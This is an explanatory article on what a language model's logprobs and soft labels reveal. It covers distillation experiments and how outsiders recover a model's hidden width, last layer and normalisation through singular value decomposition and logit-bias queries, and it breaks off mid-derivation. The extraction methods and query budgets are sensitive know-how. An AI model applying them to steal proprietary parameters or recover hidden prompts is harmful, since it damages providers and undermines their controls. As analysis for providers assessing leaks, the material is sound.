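# What non-target logits and soft labels reveal about the model that produced them

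## Logits, soft labels and what an API returns

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, scoring every token in its vocabulary and then picking one. An image classifier similarly scores every class it can assign. The scores of the options not picked depend on how the model is built, its training data and any text the operator has placed ahead of the user's question, so someone who can read them may learn things about the model that its answers alone would not reveal. A company that sells access to a model through an API (application programming interface, through which a customer's software sends questions and gets answers) has to decide how many of the scores to return.

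### From internal vector to sampled token

A toy model with a vocabulary of four tokens receives the prompt "The cat sat on the" and turns it into an internal vector, h = (2, 1). The number of entries in this vector, here only two, is the model's hidden width. The last layer is a matrix with one row per token. Multiplying a token's row by h, entry by entry, and adding up the products gives the token's raw score, or logit. The row for "mat" is (2, 1), so its logit is 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5.

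| Token | Row of last layer | Logit | Probability, T = 1 | Logprob, T = 1 | Probability, T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mat | (2, 1) | 5 | 0.842 | −0.17 | 0.609 |
| sofa | (1.5, 0) | 3 | 0.114 | −2.17 | 0.224 |
| roof | (0.5, 1) | 2 | 0.042 | −3.17 | 0.136 |
| carrot | (−1, 1) | −1 | 0.002 | −6.17 | 0.030 |

Apart from its size, this is the output stage of a typical language model as Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, describe it. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

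pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, and T is the temperature, a number (normally 1) that divides the logits before the softmax. A higher temperature spreads probability over more tokens. At T = 2, for example, "carrot" rises from 0.2% to 3%. The model then draws a token at random according to these probabilities or, under greedy decoding, picks the most likely one. If the model picks "mat", then "mat" is the target and the other three are non-target tokens. In training, the target is the token that came next in the text.

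A logprob is the natural logarithm of a token's probability. It is never above zero, and the closer it is to zero, the more probable the token. Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*, a guide for users of Google's API, gives the example of a lukewarm remark about a restaurant, with logprobs of −0.0214 for "Neutral", −4.8219 for "Positive" and −5.6293 for "Negative". These correspond to probabilities of 97.9%, 0.8% and 0.4%.

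The full column of probabilities can also serve as a label for training another model. A hard label for the cat prompt would be just "mat", while a soft label gives the probabilities of all four tokens. Training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, is called distillation. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) named the method in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. They raised the temperature when producing the soft labels so that the small probabilities would be large enough to affect training. They trained the student at the same temperature, then set it back to 1 afterwards.

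### What the softmax removes

Adding 10 to every logit in the table doesn't change the probabilities, because each exponential grows by the same factor, e¹⁰, which cancels in the division. *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* (Chen and Gong, 2026) gives the logit pairs (30, 28) and (29.875, 27.875), which both produce probabilities of 88.1% and 11.9%. The paper also shows that rounding in real hardware can expose the common constant to a user who can adjust the logits.

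Converting logits to logprobs preserves the differences between them. Every logprob in the table is the logit minus 5.17, so the gap between "mat" and "sofa" is 2 in either column. Someone who has all the logprobs therefore knows the logits up to one unknown constant per answer. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) treats these relative logits as the most an outsider can recover from a softmax.

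### Why the other scores look like by-products

Training maximises the log probability of the correct answer, so the loss on any single example does not depend on how the remaining probability is divided among the wrong answers. If "mat" gets 84.2%, the loss is 0.17 whether the other 15.8% falls mostly on "sofa" or mostly on "carrot". Hinton and colleagues call the probabilities of wrong answers "a side-effect of the learning", but explain that they still carry information. A classifier may give a BMW only a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, but that chance is still many times larger than its chance of being a carrot, and such ratios show how the model generalises. Hinton calls what these ratios teach a student model "dark knowledge".

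The word "by-product" fits language models less well. Some sentences in the training data do end in "sofa", so a token that is non-target in one example is the target in another, and training shapes its score directly. The scores are left over mainly in a commercial sense, because the customer asked for a sentence and writing it takes only one token per step.

### What an API may return

With label-only access, the user gets the model's chosen answer without probabilities. A text-only API likewise returns whole passages without probabilities. Some APIs also return top-k logprobs, the logprobs of the k most probable tokens at each position, and others return the full distribution. Any of these may also offer logit bias, a setting that lets the user add a number to the logits of chosen tokens before the softmax.

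All of these exist, though the large commercial models don't offer the last. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one of its interfaces, lists up to 20 top logprobs per position and a logit bias from −100 to 100. Support differs by model, particularly among the newer reasoning models. If a token falls outside the top 20, its logprob appears as −9999.0. Google's limit is also 20, according to Dong. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, which covers requests in OpenAI's format, lists logprobs, top logprobs and logit bias as "Ignored", so the user gets only text. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can get the full distribution. In vLLM, a common program for serving such models, setting the number of logprobs to −1 returns the whole vocabulary, according to its *sampling params* page.

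Finlayson and colleagues suppose that providers hold back full outputs because they are large and expensive to send, and perhaps also to prevent abuse. The outputs are indeed large, at 200 kilobytes for every token of text with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 16 bits per score. The top few scores have legitimate uses, however. Dong lists sending a classification to a human when the two best answers score nearly the same, accepting an answer only above 90% confidence, autocomplete, and checking whether retrieved documents support what the model wrote. Logit bias lets customers block unwanted words.

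### How much one answer can carry

The example service is a hypothetical API that returns top-20 logprobs from a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a hidden width of 4,096. Finlayson and colleagues use the same vocabulary size and width, as an approximation of OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo, to estimate the cost of their methods.

A token chosen from 100,000 possibilities carries at most log₂ 100,000 ≈ 16.6 bits. It carries less in practice because common tokens appear far more often than rare ones and random sampling adds noise.

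Twenty logprobs at 16 bits each take 320 bits. Identifying the twenty tokens takes another 20 × 16.6 = 332 bits, for a total of about 650. This is an overestimate because the list is sorted, which removes roughly 60 bits.

A full distribution of 100,000 logits at 16 bits each would seem to hold 1.6 million bits, but the 4,096 numbers of the internal vector determine all the logits, so they can't vary independently. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) proves that a full next-token distribution can be compressed without loss into as many numbers as the model's hidden width. Someone who already knows the last layer therefore gets at most 4,096 numbers from each answer, or 65,536 bits at 16 bits each. A series of answers also carries information about the last layer itself to someone who doesn't know it.

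| Returned for one token | Upper limit | What logit bias adds |
|---|---|---|
| A yes/no label | 1 bit | The bias at which the label flips equals the gap between the two logits |
| The token alone | 16.6 bits | The same search, token by token, yields all the relative logits |
| Top-20 logprobs | about 650 bits | The user chooses which tokens enter the top 20 |
| Full distribution, last layer known | 65,536 bits | Nothing, in exact arithmetic |

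The toy model shows how the search in the third column works. Under greedy decoding, the model picks "mat" over "roof" until the bias on "roof" exceeds 3, the difference between their logits. The user can therefore find this difference without seeing either logit.

These limits apply to a single position, and a user can collect more output. Forty tokens of plain text can reveal at most about as much information as one set of top-20 logprobs. If the service computes its logprobs after adding the logit bias, a user can keep the top token in the list as a reference, push 19 others into the list with each query, and cover the whole vocabulary in 5,264 queries.

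A limit on bits also doesn't measure harm. Whether a particular patient's record was in the training data is only one bit, but it is sensitive. The last layer of the example service contains 409.6 million numbers, yet Carlini and colleagues, who extracted such layers from OpenAI's models, see "no immediate practical consequences" in someone's learning one. The limit can still rule out some leaks. A hidden prompt of 100 arbitrary tokens amounts to 1,661 bits, which cannot fit into one set of top-20 logprobs but could fit into three. Real prompts are more predictable than arbitrary tokens, so they need fewer bits.

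### The test for each leak

The number of bits in the probabilities matters less than what they let someone learn with fewer queries than labels or text would require. Someone who sees only text can eventually estimate the probabilities by sampling repeatedly. When the toy model is asked the same question repeatedly, "carrot" appears about once in 480 draws, and estimating its probability to within 10% of its value takes about 48,000 draws. One response with logprobs gives that probability directly.

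Other API settings change how many queries an attacker needs. OpenAI's interface accepts temperatures up to 2, and at 2 "carrot" appears once in 33 draws. Squaring the ratio of two tokens' frequencies then recovers their ratio at temperature 1. This method isn't available for Anthropic's newer models through its compatibility interface, which caps temperature at 1 and rejects lower values. Logit bias helps more than temperature. The best method of Carlini and colleagues took 3.7 queries per logit with logit bias but no logprobs, and 0.25 with both logit bias and top-5 logprobs. Withholding logprobs therefore multiplies the queries by about fifteen, which slows an attacker but hardly prevents the attack.

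Rough probability estimates are sometimes enough to test a model's origins. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) describes a test that needs only the ranking of the probabilities to be about right. With at most 16 samples for each prefix, the test still gave p-values below 0.001 on the open model OLMo-7B. It worked from text, but used three million text samples.

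Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, compared a model's bare answer with the scores behind it. They used vision-language models, which take in images as well as text. They showed the models computer-drawn scenes of cubes, spheres and cylinders and asked whether a certain object was there, to be answered in one word, which conveys a single bit. They then trained simple classifiers to read the object's colour from the scores or from the model's internal state. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the classifiers were right 14% of the time using the top two scores, 48% using the top 20 and 85% using the internal state, compared with 12% for guessing. The question often named the colour, which must have helped, but classifiers also beat chance on attributes that the question left out. Background objects were harder to read. Using the top 20 scores, classifiers did no better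 than guessing on two of the four background attributes. About 100 queries were enough to train a classifier that beat chance, and the gains levelled off near 5,000.

The scores therefore contain a good deal of information that the answer does not. Whether this is a leak depends on who sees them. A user who can question the model about the image could just ask what colour the sphere is, which would be cheaper than working it out from the scores. The scores matter to someone who sees the output but cannot ask freely, or who asks about something the model will not discuss.

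There are six things that may leak, and the comparison differs for each:

- The model's construction, meaning its hidden width, last layer and number format. Can someone recover these from chosen tokens alone, with or without logit bias, and for how many more queries?
- Its behaviour, which a rival may copy by model extraction, the recovery of a model's parameters or of a working copy from its answers. For the same money, does a student trained on probabilities end up closer to the teacher than one trained on text?
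- Its identity. Do the probabilities show which model stands behind an API, or that the operator has changed it, sooner than a comparison of written answers would?
- Its training data. Membership inference tests whether a given record was in the training set; how much accuracy does it lose when only the label comes back? Soft labels raise a further question, whether a student picks up memorised records that hard labels would not have passed on.
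- Its hidden prompt. Do the probabilities recover the operator's instructions more often than simply asking the model to repeat them?
- Its dispositions, such as a preference or a harmful tendency. In subliminal learning a student acquires a teacher's trait from outputs with no apparent connection to it. Does the trait pass more readily through soft labels than through sampled text?

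## Measuring what the non-target probabilities teach a student

Several of these leaks occur through distillation, because a student can learn whatever information its teacher's outputs contain. Accuracy is a poor measure of what a student learned from its teacher, even when a student trained on soft labels is compared with one trained on hard labels, because soft labels improve students partly for reasons unrelated to the particular teacher.

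### The loss and its temperature

The usual distillation loss has two terms:

L = (1 − α) H(y, q) + α T² KL(p ‖ q)

H(y, q) is the ordinary training loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the student gives the correct answer y at temperature 1. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(p ‖ q) = Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ), measures how far the student's probabilities q are from the teacher's probabilities p, both taken at temperature T, and is zero only when they match. The weight α sets the balance between the two terms, and Hinton and colleagues generally got their best results with most of the weight on the soft term. The gradients of that term shrink as 1/T², so without the factor T², changing the temperature would also change the balance.

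"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" uses handwritten digits to illustrate why temperature matters. A good classifier may give one image of a 2 a probability of one in a million of being a 3 and one in a billion of being a 7, and give another 2 the reverse. A student could learn from these probabilities which 2s look like 3s, but at temperature 1 they barely affect the loss. At temperature 20, the 3 in the first image gets half the probability of the 2, and the 7 gets about a third, although the ratio between 3 and 7 shrinks from 1,000 to 1.4.

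At very high temperatures, minimising the loss amounts to matching the teacher's logits, including strongly negative ones that the teacher's own training hardly constrained and that may be mostly noise. A small student has little capacity to spare for fitting noise. With 30 units in each hidden layer, Hinton's student networks did best at temperatures between 2.5 and 4, while with 300 or more units, all temperatures above 8 worked about equally well.

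### The student that never saw a 3

In their main test on digits, Hinton and colleagues trained a teacher with two hidden layers of 1,200 units, which made 67 errors on the test set. A smaller network with 800 units per layer made 146 errors when it learned from hard labels alone, but 74 when it also had to match the teacher's soft labels at a temperature of 20.

They then removed every 3 from the images used to train the student. A student learning from hard labels would then have no reason to answer "3". The student with soft labels made 206 errors, 133 of them on the 1,010 threes in the test set, so it recognised most of them. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the probability the teacher gave to "3" on images of other digits.

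Most of the remaining errors came from the student's bias for the class "3", a constant that the network adds to that class's logit whatever the image. No training image had been a 3, so the student had learned a bias that was much too low. When Hinton and colleagues raised it by 3.5, total errors fell to 109, with only 14 on 3s, so the student got 98.6% of the 3s right. The change added 22 errors on the other digits. They chose the value 3.5 using the test set, which makes the result look slightly better than it should, and anyone copying a real model would need some labelled 3s to find the right value.

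A harsher version of the experiment trained the student on only the 7s and 8s. The student misclassified 47.3% of the test set, but lowering the biases of those two classes by 7.6 reduced the error to 13.2%. It had learned to recognise most examples of the other eight digits from the teacher's soft labels for 7s and 8s.

### Splitting the loss into a target part and a non-target part

Zhao, Cui and colleagues (2022), in *Decoupled Knowledge Distillation*, showed how to separate what a soft label conveys about the right answer from what it conveys about the wrong ones. Write pₜ for the teacher's probability of the target and qₜ for the student's. Each non-target probability is then pᵢ = (1 − pₜ) p̂ᵢ, where the p̂ᵢ are the teacher's probabilities among the wrong answers only, rescaled to sum to one. The student's split the same way. Substituting into the divergence gives

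KL(p ‖ q) = pₜ ln(pₜ / qₜ) + (1 − pₜ) Σ p̂ᵢ [ln((1 − pₜ) / (1 − qₜ)) + ln(p̂ᵢ / q̂ᵢ)]

The p̂ᵢ sum to one, so the first logarithm in the brackets comes out of the sum and joins the term for the target. The two together are the divergence between two yes/no distributions, "target or not". What remains is a divergence among the wrong answers:

KD = TCKD + (1 − pₜ) NCKD

Target-class knowledge distillation (TCKD) is zero when the student and teacher assign the target class the same probability, and non-target-class knowledge distillation (NCKD) is zero when they split the remaining probability among the other classes in the same proportions.

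If a teacher gives three classes probabilities of (0.90, 0.08, 0.02), where the first is the target, and a student gives (0.90, 0.02, 0.08), they agree on the target, so TCKD is zero. Rescaled to sum to 1, the teacher's probabilities for the two wrong classes are (0.8, 0.2) and the student's are (0.2, 0.8), so NCKD is 0.8 ln 4 − 0.2 ln 4 = 0.83 nats. The loss multiplies NCKD by 1 − 0.90, so the student's reversal of the wrong classes adds only 0.083 nats. If the teacher gave the target 0.99, the same NCKD would add only 0.008 nats.

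A higher temperature counteracts this factor. At T = 4, the same teacher assigns only 52% probability to the target, and with the T² scaling included, the disagreement contributes 0.46 nats.

Zhao and colleagues trained students on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, to test what each part contributes. They also used the ordinary hard-label loss for every student. The figures are percentages of test images classified correctly.

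| Student and teacher | Hard labels | Both parts | Target part only | Non-target part only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet8×4 from ResNet32×4 | 72.50 | 73.63 | 68.63 | 74.26 |
| ShuffleNet-V1 from ResNet32×4 | 70.50 | 74.29 | 70.52 | 74.91 |
| WRN-16-2 from WRN-40-2 | 73.26 | 74.96 | 70.96 | 74.76 |
| ShuffleNet-V1 from WRN-40-2 | 70.50 | 74.92 | 70.62 | 75.12 |

The target part alone did not help two students and harmed the other two. The non-target part alone did about as well as the full loss, and slightly better in three cases. That small gain may come from the non-target part's weight rather than its content, because Zhao and colleagues gave it a weight of 1 in these runs instead of 1 − pₜ.

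They suggest that the target part conveys how difficult each example is, which helps little when the training set is easy to fit. On harder data, adding it to the non-target part gained 1.51 and 0.85 points for two students under strong image augmentation (random distortions of the training images), 0.64 points with 30% of the labels wrong, and 0.32 points on the larger ImageNet collection. An API that returned only the probability of the chosen answer would reveal the target part but withhold the non-target part, from which these students learned most.

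### Information or regularisation

Researchers disagree about why the non-target probabilities help. Hinton argues that they carry information about which classes the teacher treats as similar. The rival explanation is regularisation, which means anything in training that keeps a model from fitting its data too closely. If that is right, almost any soft label would do. Label smoothing, an older technique, makes soft labels without a teacher by taking a little probability from the correct answer and spreading it evenly over all classes. Others think soft labels mainly reduce the weight given in training to examples that are difficult for the teacher. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) still found no consensus.

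Furlanello, Lipton and colleagues (2018), in *Born-Again Neural Networks*, devised the most direct control. They left the teacher's highest probability in place and shuffled the others among the remaining classes. A permuted label is exactly as soft as the original and has the same numbers in it, but it no longer says which wrong answers are plausible. They also tested the weighting explanation, by training students on hard labels and weighting each example by the teacher's confidence. Students and teachers had the same architecture, so the teacher's own error rate shows what hard labels achieve. These are percentages of errors on CIFAR-100:

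| Network | Teacher (hard labels) | Full soft labels | Permuted soft labels | Hard labels weighted by confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-112-33 | 18.25 | 16.95 | 17.84 | 17.84 |
| DenseNet-90-60 | 17.69 | 16.69 | 17.43 | 17.42 |
| DenseNet-80-80 | 17.16 | 16.36 | 16.84 | 17.16 |
| DenseNet-80-120 | 16.87 | 16.00 | 16.34 | 17.12 |

Permuted labels kept between 26% and 61% of the improvement, which partly supports both sides. Soft labels help even when the class similarities are scrambled, but for three of the four networks, most of the gain depended on the real similarities. Confidence weighting helped two networks, left one unchanged and hurt the largest. The percentages are rough because the differences are a few tenths of a point and there is only one error rate per network.

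*Revisiting Knowledge Distillation via Label Smoothing Regularization* (Yuan, Tay and colleagues, 2019) took the case for regularisation further by pointing out that the distillation loss has the same form as the label smoothing loss, with the teacher's distribution in place of the uniform one. Experiments with teachers that could hardly have learned anything about class similarities led to this comparison. On CIFAR-100, a teacher trained for a single epoch (one pass through the data), with only 15% accuracy, raised a MobileNetV2 student's accuracy from 68.38% to 70.65%. The same student reached 71.05% with the fully trained teacher. Yuan and colleagues then tried an invented teacher that put 99% on the correct class, divided the rest equally among the other classes, and softened the result with a high temperature. The student reached 70.88% with this teacher, compared with 69.32% with ordinary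 label smoothing.

This is good evidence that a student can gain accuracy without a knowledgeable teacher. Real soft labels may still contain knowledge. The invented teacher could not have taught a student that had never seen a 3 to recognise one, because it gives "3" the same small probability on every image of another digit.

In *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019) removed information from the non-target probabilities by changing how the teacher was trained. A digit classifier trained with label smoothing had a lower error rate than one trained with hard labels and dropout (0.59% against 0.67%), but its student had a higher error rate (0.91% against 0.74%). The teachers also differed in dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, so the digit result alone is weak evidence about label smoothing. On CIFAR-10 photographs, they trained all students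 in the same way and changed only the labels. Students of label-smoothed teachers did no better, and sometimes worse, than students trained with label smoothing and no teacher.

Their explanation is that label smoothing pushes a network to treat all wrong classes as equally wrong, so every image of a dog gets much the same logits. They estimated how much information the gap between two logits carries about which training image the network was given. For the teacher trained with label smoothing, this fell late in training to just above one bit, which is little more than is needed to tell the two classes apart, and a hard label would already provide that bit.

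*Is Label Smoothing Truly Incompatible with Knowledge Distillation* (2021) disputes the idea that smoothing erases the information. Its evidence is that the relations between classes remain in a smoothed teacher's probabilities when they are averaged over all images of a class.

Both findings can be true, because Müller's measurement concerns single images and the 2021 rebuttal concerns class averages. *Deep Probabilistic Supervision for Image Classification* (Adelöw, Gamba and Maki, 2025) splits each soft label into the average for its class and the image's deviation from that average. The average may record that dogs resemble cats, while the deviation records that this dog looks unusually like a cat. Adelöw and colleagues also found that networks trained on their own soft predictions tend to lose the deviations, to varying degrees, if hard labels stay in the loss.

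### Resemblance to the teacher

Later work has superseded these controls by testing whether the student ends up resembling its teacher, which is the question that matters to someone worried about leaks.

Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, trained more than 4,000 models on images, sound and text and counted how often each model's answer differed from the teacher's. They compared distilled students with models retrained independently from the same starting weights, and with students whose "teacher" gave every class the same probability. On Tiny ImageNet, 200 classes of small photographs, the results depended heavily on how the teacher had trained:

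| Model | Differs from plain teacher | Differs from augmented teacher | Accuracy, augmented setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently retrained | 15.3% | 19.6% | 64.0% |
| Distilled, 90% weight on teacher | 15.1% | 13.6% | 64.2% |
| Uniform labels, 50% weight | 21.4% | 24.0% | 65.7% |

The most accurate model in the last column had no teacher, and it resembled the teacher less than an independently trained model did. The distilled student barely improved in accuracy but moved six points closer to the augmented teacher. Using accuracy to measure what soft labels convey would therefore lead to the opposite of the correct conclusion.

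The plain teacher had fitted its training images nearly perfectly, so at temperature 1 its soft labels for those images were practically hard labels and could teach a student almost nothing more. Image augmentation kept the other teacher's predictions less certain.

Where students did become more like the teacher, agreement rose most on the teacher's mistakes. With the augmented teacher, agreement on answers the teacher got wrong rose by about 12 points, far more than on answers it got right. Mason-Williams and colleagues treat this as a safety problem. Some imbalance is expected, because independent models already agree on most of what the teacher gets right, which leaves less room for agreement to rise. Shared mistakes are still the best sign that a student has learned something specific to its teacher.

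Kang and Kim (2026), in *What Do Students Learn?*, compared the internal vectors of 20 teachers, 20 distilled students and 20 ordinary models of the students' size, grouping recurring patterns in the vectors into shared features. Students had 170 features in common with teachers, while ordinary models had 96. Students also used about 60 features per image, close to the teachers' 59, while ordinary models used 71.

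Kang and Kim interpret this as regularisation because the students dropped rare features that fit only a few images. The overlap of 170 looks more like evidence of information, but the comparison included no students trained on flat soft labels, so it can't distinguish between the two explanations.

They also compared the teachers' average probabilities for wrong classes with the mistakes of ordinary models trained without a teacher, and found a correlation of 0.85. Much of the class-level dark knowledge therefore comes from the dataset. This affects what a provider has to protect, because a rival with similar data could get a rough version of that knowledge by training a small model and counting how often it confuses each pair of classes. The information specific to the teacher is mostly in finer detail.

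Work on calibration explains why some teachers pass on more than others. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. Kim, Park and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Teacher Calibration in Knowledge Distillation*, distilled 17 teachers into two kinds of student. The teacher's calibration error, measured over all classes and not only the top one, accounted for 92% of the variation in accuracy for one kind of student and 90% for the other, compared with 68% and 56% for the teacher's own accuracy. The researchers argue that an overconfident soft label amounts to a mixture of a well-calibrated one and a hard label, so less of it is worth learning. The result doesn't settle whether soft labels help by revealing information or by regularising, since a less confident teacher does more of both.

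I think both effects are real, and that regularisation explains much of the gain in accuracy while the information in the non-target probabilities explains the student's resemblance to the teacher.

### Truncated labels

When only top-k logprobs are available, how one fills in the missing probabilities can determine whether soft labels help or hurt a student compared with hard labels. In *Sparse Logit Sampling*, Anshumann, Zaidi and colleagues (2025) trained language models of 300 million parameters with a teacher ten times larger. Students trained on hard labels, the actual next tokens, had a loss of 2.81, and those trained on the teacher's full distribution had a loss of 2.75. Training on the top 5 probabilities gave 2.96, which is worse than hard labels. The top 25 gave 2.82, and students came close to the full-distribution result only with around the top 300.

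Dropping the tail trains the student to treat every token in it as impossible. If one keeps only "mat" and "sofa" from the cat example and rescales them, "mat" rises from 84.2% to 88.1% and "roof" falls to zero. When Anshumann and colleagues gave the missing probability to the actual next token instead of rescaling, the top 20 recovered 73% of the gap between hard labels and the full distribution. A provider that tested only the rescaled version could wrongly conclude that top-20 logprobs are less useful to a copier than plain text.

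They also found a method that needs no list of probabilities: drawing tokens at random from the teacher's distribution and using their frequencies as the label. An average of 12 distinct tokens per position matched the full distribution. A user who sees only the teacher's text can get the same frequencies by sampling repeatedly, but doing so at every position of a large text would take an enormous number of requests.

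### A procedure for one's own model

Start with inputs that the teacher did not train on, record its full distribution for each, and make several sets of labels from the same record. For the teacher output (0.90, 0.08, 0.02) they look like this:

| Label set | Example | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | (1, 0, 0) | The chosen answer |
| Flat | (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) | Confidence in that answer |
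| Permuted | (0.90, 0.02, 0.08) | The same numbers, on the wrong classes |
| Truncated, top 2 | (0.90, 0.08, remainder unknown) | What the API would return |
| Full | (0.90, 0.08, 0.02) | Everything |

1. Train about ten students on each set, with the same starting weights and order of data across sets, so that only the labels differ. Train ten more on the original data without the teacher.
2. On fresh inputs, measure each student's accuracy, its agreement with the teacher, and its agreement on the inputs that the teacher gets wrong.
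3. Compare full with permuted labels to see what the identity of the likely wrong answers is worth, and flat with hard labels to see what softness and confidence are worth. Divide the gain of truncated over hard labels by the gain of full over hard labels. The result is the share that survives the API's limit.
4. Remove one class from the students' inputs and repeat. Correct the bias for that class on a small labelled set, separate from the test set. Flat labels should fail here, so any success with full labels comes from information.

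For a language model, it is better to permute the non-target probabilities only within the top 20 or so tokens. Shuffling them across the whole vocabulary would move a plausible word's probability to gibberish, and that alone would make students do badly.

Several things can mislead the comparison:

- Inputs that the teacher has already fitted. Its labels for them are nearly hard, and all the students will look alike.
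- One temperature for everything. Hinton used 20 for digits, while Busbridge and colleagues got their best language-model students at 1. Mason-Williams and colleagues found that higher temperatures reduced resemblance to the teacher. Tune each label set separately.
- A weak recipe for soft labels. *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation* (2026) reports an average benchmark score of 51.9 for a Qwen student with purely soft labels and 55.2 with soft labels at some positions and hard ones at others. Regularising the soft-label student got it to 54.5, and mixing in random labels dropped it to 49.0.
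- Confidence that stands in for difficulty. *Introspective Learning by Distilling Knowledge from Online Self-explanation* (2020) adds a useful control, which shuffles the teacher's confidence among the examples in a batch. If shuffled weights help as much as real ones, the teacher's sense of difficulty isn't the cause.
- Comparisons between teachers. A better teacher can produce a worse student, as Busbridge and colleagues observed. Larger teachers also tend to give flatter non-target probabilities in a similar order, according to *Exploring Dark Knowledge under Various Teacher Capacities and Addressing Capacity Mismatch* (2024). Check calibration and label smoothing before blaming anything else.
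- Routes that the permutation test doesn't cover. Soft labels can carry records that the teacher memorised and the student never saw, as *Dataset distillation for memorized data* (2025) found, and a student that shares the teacher's starting weights can learn even from logits that stand for no class.

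## Recovering a language model's width, last layer and number format

Distillation copies a model's behavior without revealing how the model is built. Some of that structure can be recovered from the model's scores using linear algebra, with no training. In 2024, two groups independently used this method to measure the hidden width of commercial language models, and one of them also copied entire last layers.

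### Why the logits lie in a subspace

Take the toy model from the first section with only three tokens, "mat", "sofa" and "roof", whose rows in the last layer are (2, 1), (1.5, 0) and (0.5, 1). These are its logits for three different prompts:

| Internal vector | mat | sofa | roof |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| (1, 3) | 5 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| (0, 2) | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The logit of "mat" is always the sum of the other two, because its row is the sum of their rows. Plotted in three dimensions, the model's outputs all lie on one plane through the origin. Other rows would give a different plane, but three rows of two numbers each are always linearly dependent, so the logits would still satisfy some linear equation.

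The general proof is just as short. Let v be the size of the vocabulary, d the hidden width and W the last layer, with columns w₁ to w_d. The logits for an internal vector h are

z = Wh = h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + … + h_d w_d

Every logit vector is therefore a combination of the same d columns of W, so all logit vectors lie in a subspace of at most d dimensions. If the outputs for n prompts form the columns of a matrix Q, and the internal vectors form the columns of H, then Q = WH. The rank of Q, which is the number of linearly independent columns, is at most d. It equals d if W has no redundant columns and the prompts are varied enough for the internal vectors to span all d dimensions. In the example service, with 100,000 tokens and a width of 4,096, the logits satisfy 95,904 independent linear equations.

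APIs return logprobs, which equal the logits minus an unknown constant that changes with each answer. Subtracting the logprob of a reference token R removes the constant and leaves zᵢ − z_R = (rᵢ − r_R) · h, where rᵢ is the row for token i. These differences are still a fixed matrix times h, so they span at most d dimensions. The three-token model is too small to show this limit because it has only two differences, which vary freely. If "carrot" is added back with its row of (−1, 1), the limit shows up again, because the gap between "carrot" and "mat" is always twice the gap between "roof" and "mat". In the first section's table of logprobs, these gaps are 6 and 3.

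### Counting dimensions with singular values

An outsider can find the model's width, d, by collecting outputs until every new one is a linear combination of earlier ones. This usually takes d outputs.

Singular value decomposition can be used to find the rank of Q. It writes Q as a sum of rank-one matrices, each weighted by its singular value, and the rank is the number of non-zero singular values. The three outputs in the table above have singular values of 9.04, 1.93 and 0, so the toy model's width is 2.

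With real models, rounding makes the surplus singular values tiny instead of zero, so Carlini and colleagues look for the largest ratio between each value and the next. On Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048, the number of substantial singular values rose with the number of queries until it reached 2,048 and then stopped. They tested six open models, the widest at 8,192, and their width estimates were off by at most one for five of them. Storing the weights of Llama-7B in 8 or 4 bits made no difference.

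The exception was GPT-2 Small, for which the method recovered a width of 757 instead of 768. The model's internal vectors barely use the other eleven directions, which are detectable only in higher-precision arithmetic. The method therefore measures how many directions a model uses, which can be fewer than its width.

Most language models normalise the internal vector just before the last layer, and a small variation of the method reveals whether they use RMSNorm or LayerNorm. RMSNorm only rescales the vector, while LayerNorm first subtracts its mean, which removes one dimension. LayerNorm then usually adds a learned constant that hides the missing dimension. Subtracting the average output from every output cancels that constant, so the number of dimensions the outputs span drops by one for LayerNorm and stays the same for RMSNorm. Carlini and colleagues saw this drop in two of OpenAI's models,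 ada and babbage.

### The last layer, up to an unknown matrix

The same decomposition, Q = UΣVᵀ, yields the last layer up to an invertible linear transformation. Discarding the negligible singular values leaves UΣ with one row per token and d columns. These columns span the same subspace as the columns of W, so UΣ = WG for some invertible d × d matrix G.

No number of queries can reveal G without further assumptions about the internal vectors, because a model with last layer WG and internal vectors G⁻¹h gives exactly the same logits. In the toy model, if G has rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), the last layer's rows become (2, 3), (1.5, 1.5) and (0.5, 1.5), and the first internal vector becomes (1, 1). The logits are still 5, 3 and 2.

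One such assumption is that normalisation gives all internal vectors the same length, so they lie on a sphere. The last layer stretches this sphere into an ellipsoid. Fitting the ellipsoid to the outputs narrows the unknown matrix from any invertible matrix to a rotation, possibly with a reflection. Carlini and colleagues did this on Pythia-14M, a very small model. At a width of 4,096, the fit would need about 8.4 million full outputs. The computing time grows as the sixth power of the width, so doubling the width multiplies it by 64.

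The remaining rotation cannot be recovered from the logits. In *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, Khilar (2026) recovered the last layer of a synthetic model of width 64 to machine precision, except for a rotation, and explains that rotating every internal vector and counter-rotating the layer changes no output. Carlini and colleagues had already proved that no one can extract W exactly from the logits of a standard transformer. When Khilar added random noise to the logits, the recovered width was still correct with noise as large as the logits' own scale, but errors in the recovered layer grew in proportion to the noise.

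### Rebuilding full distributions from a short list

All this requires full outputs, which the large commercial APIs did not return. Until early 2024, however, OpenAI's API computed its top logprobs after adding the user's logit bias. A user could add a large bias B to k − 1 tokens, which pushed them into the top k alongside R, the model's own first choice. The reported logprobs y then gave the difference between the original logits:

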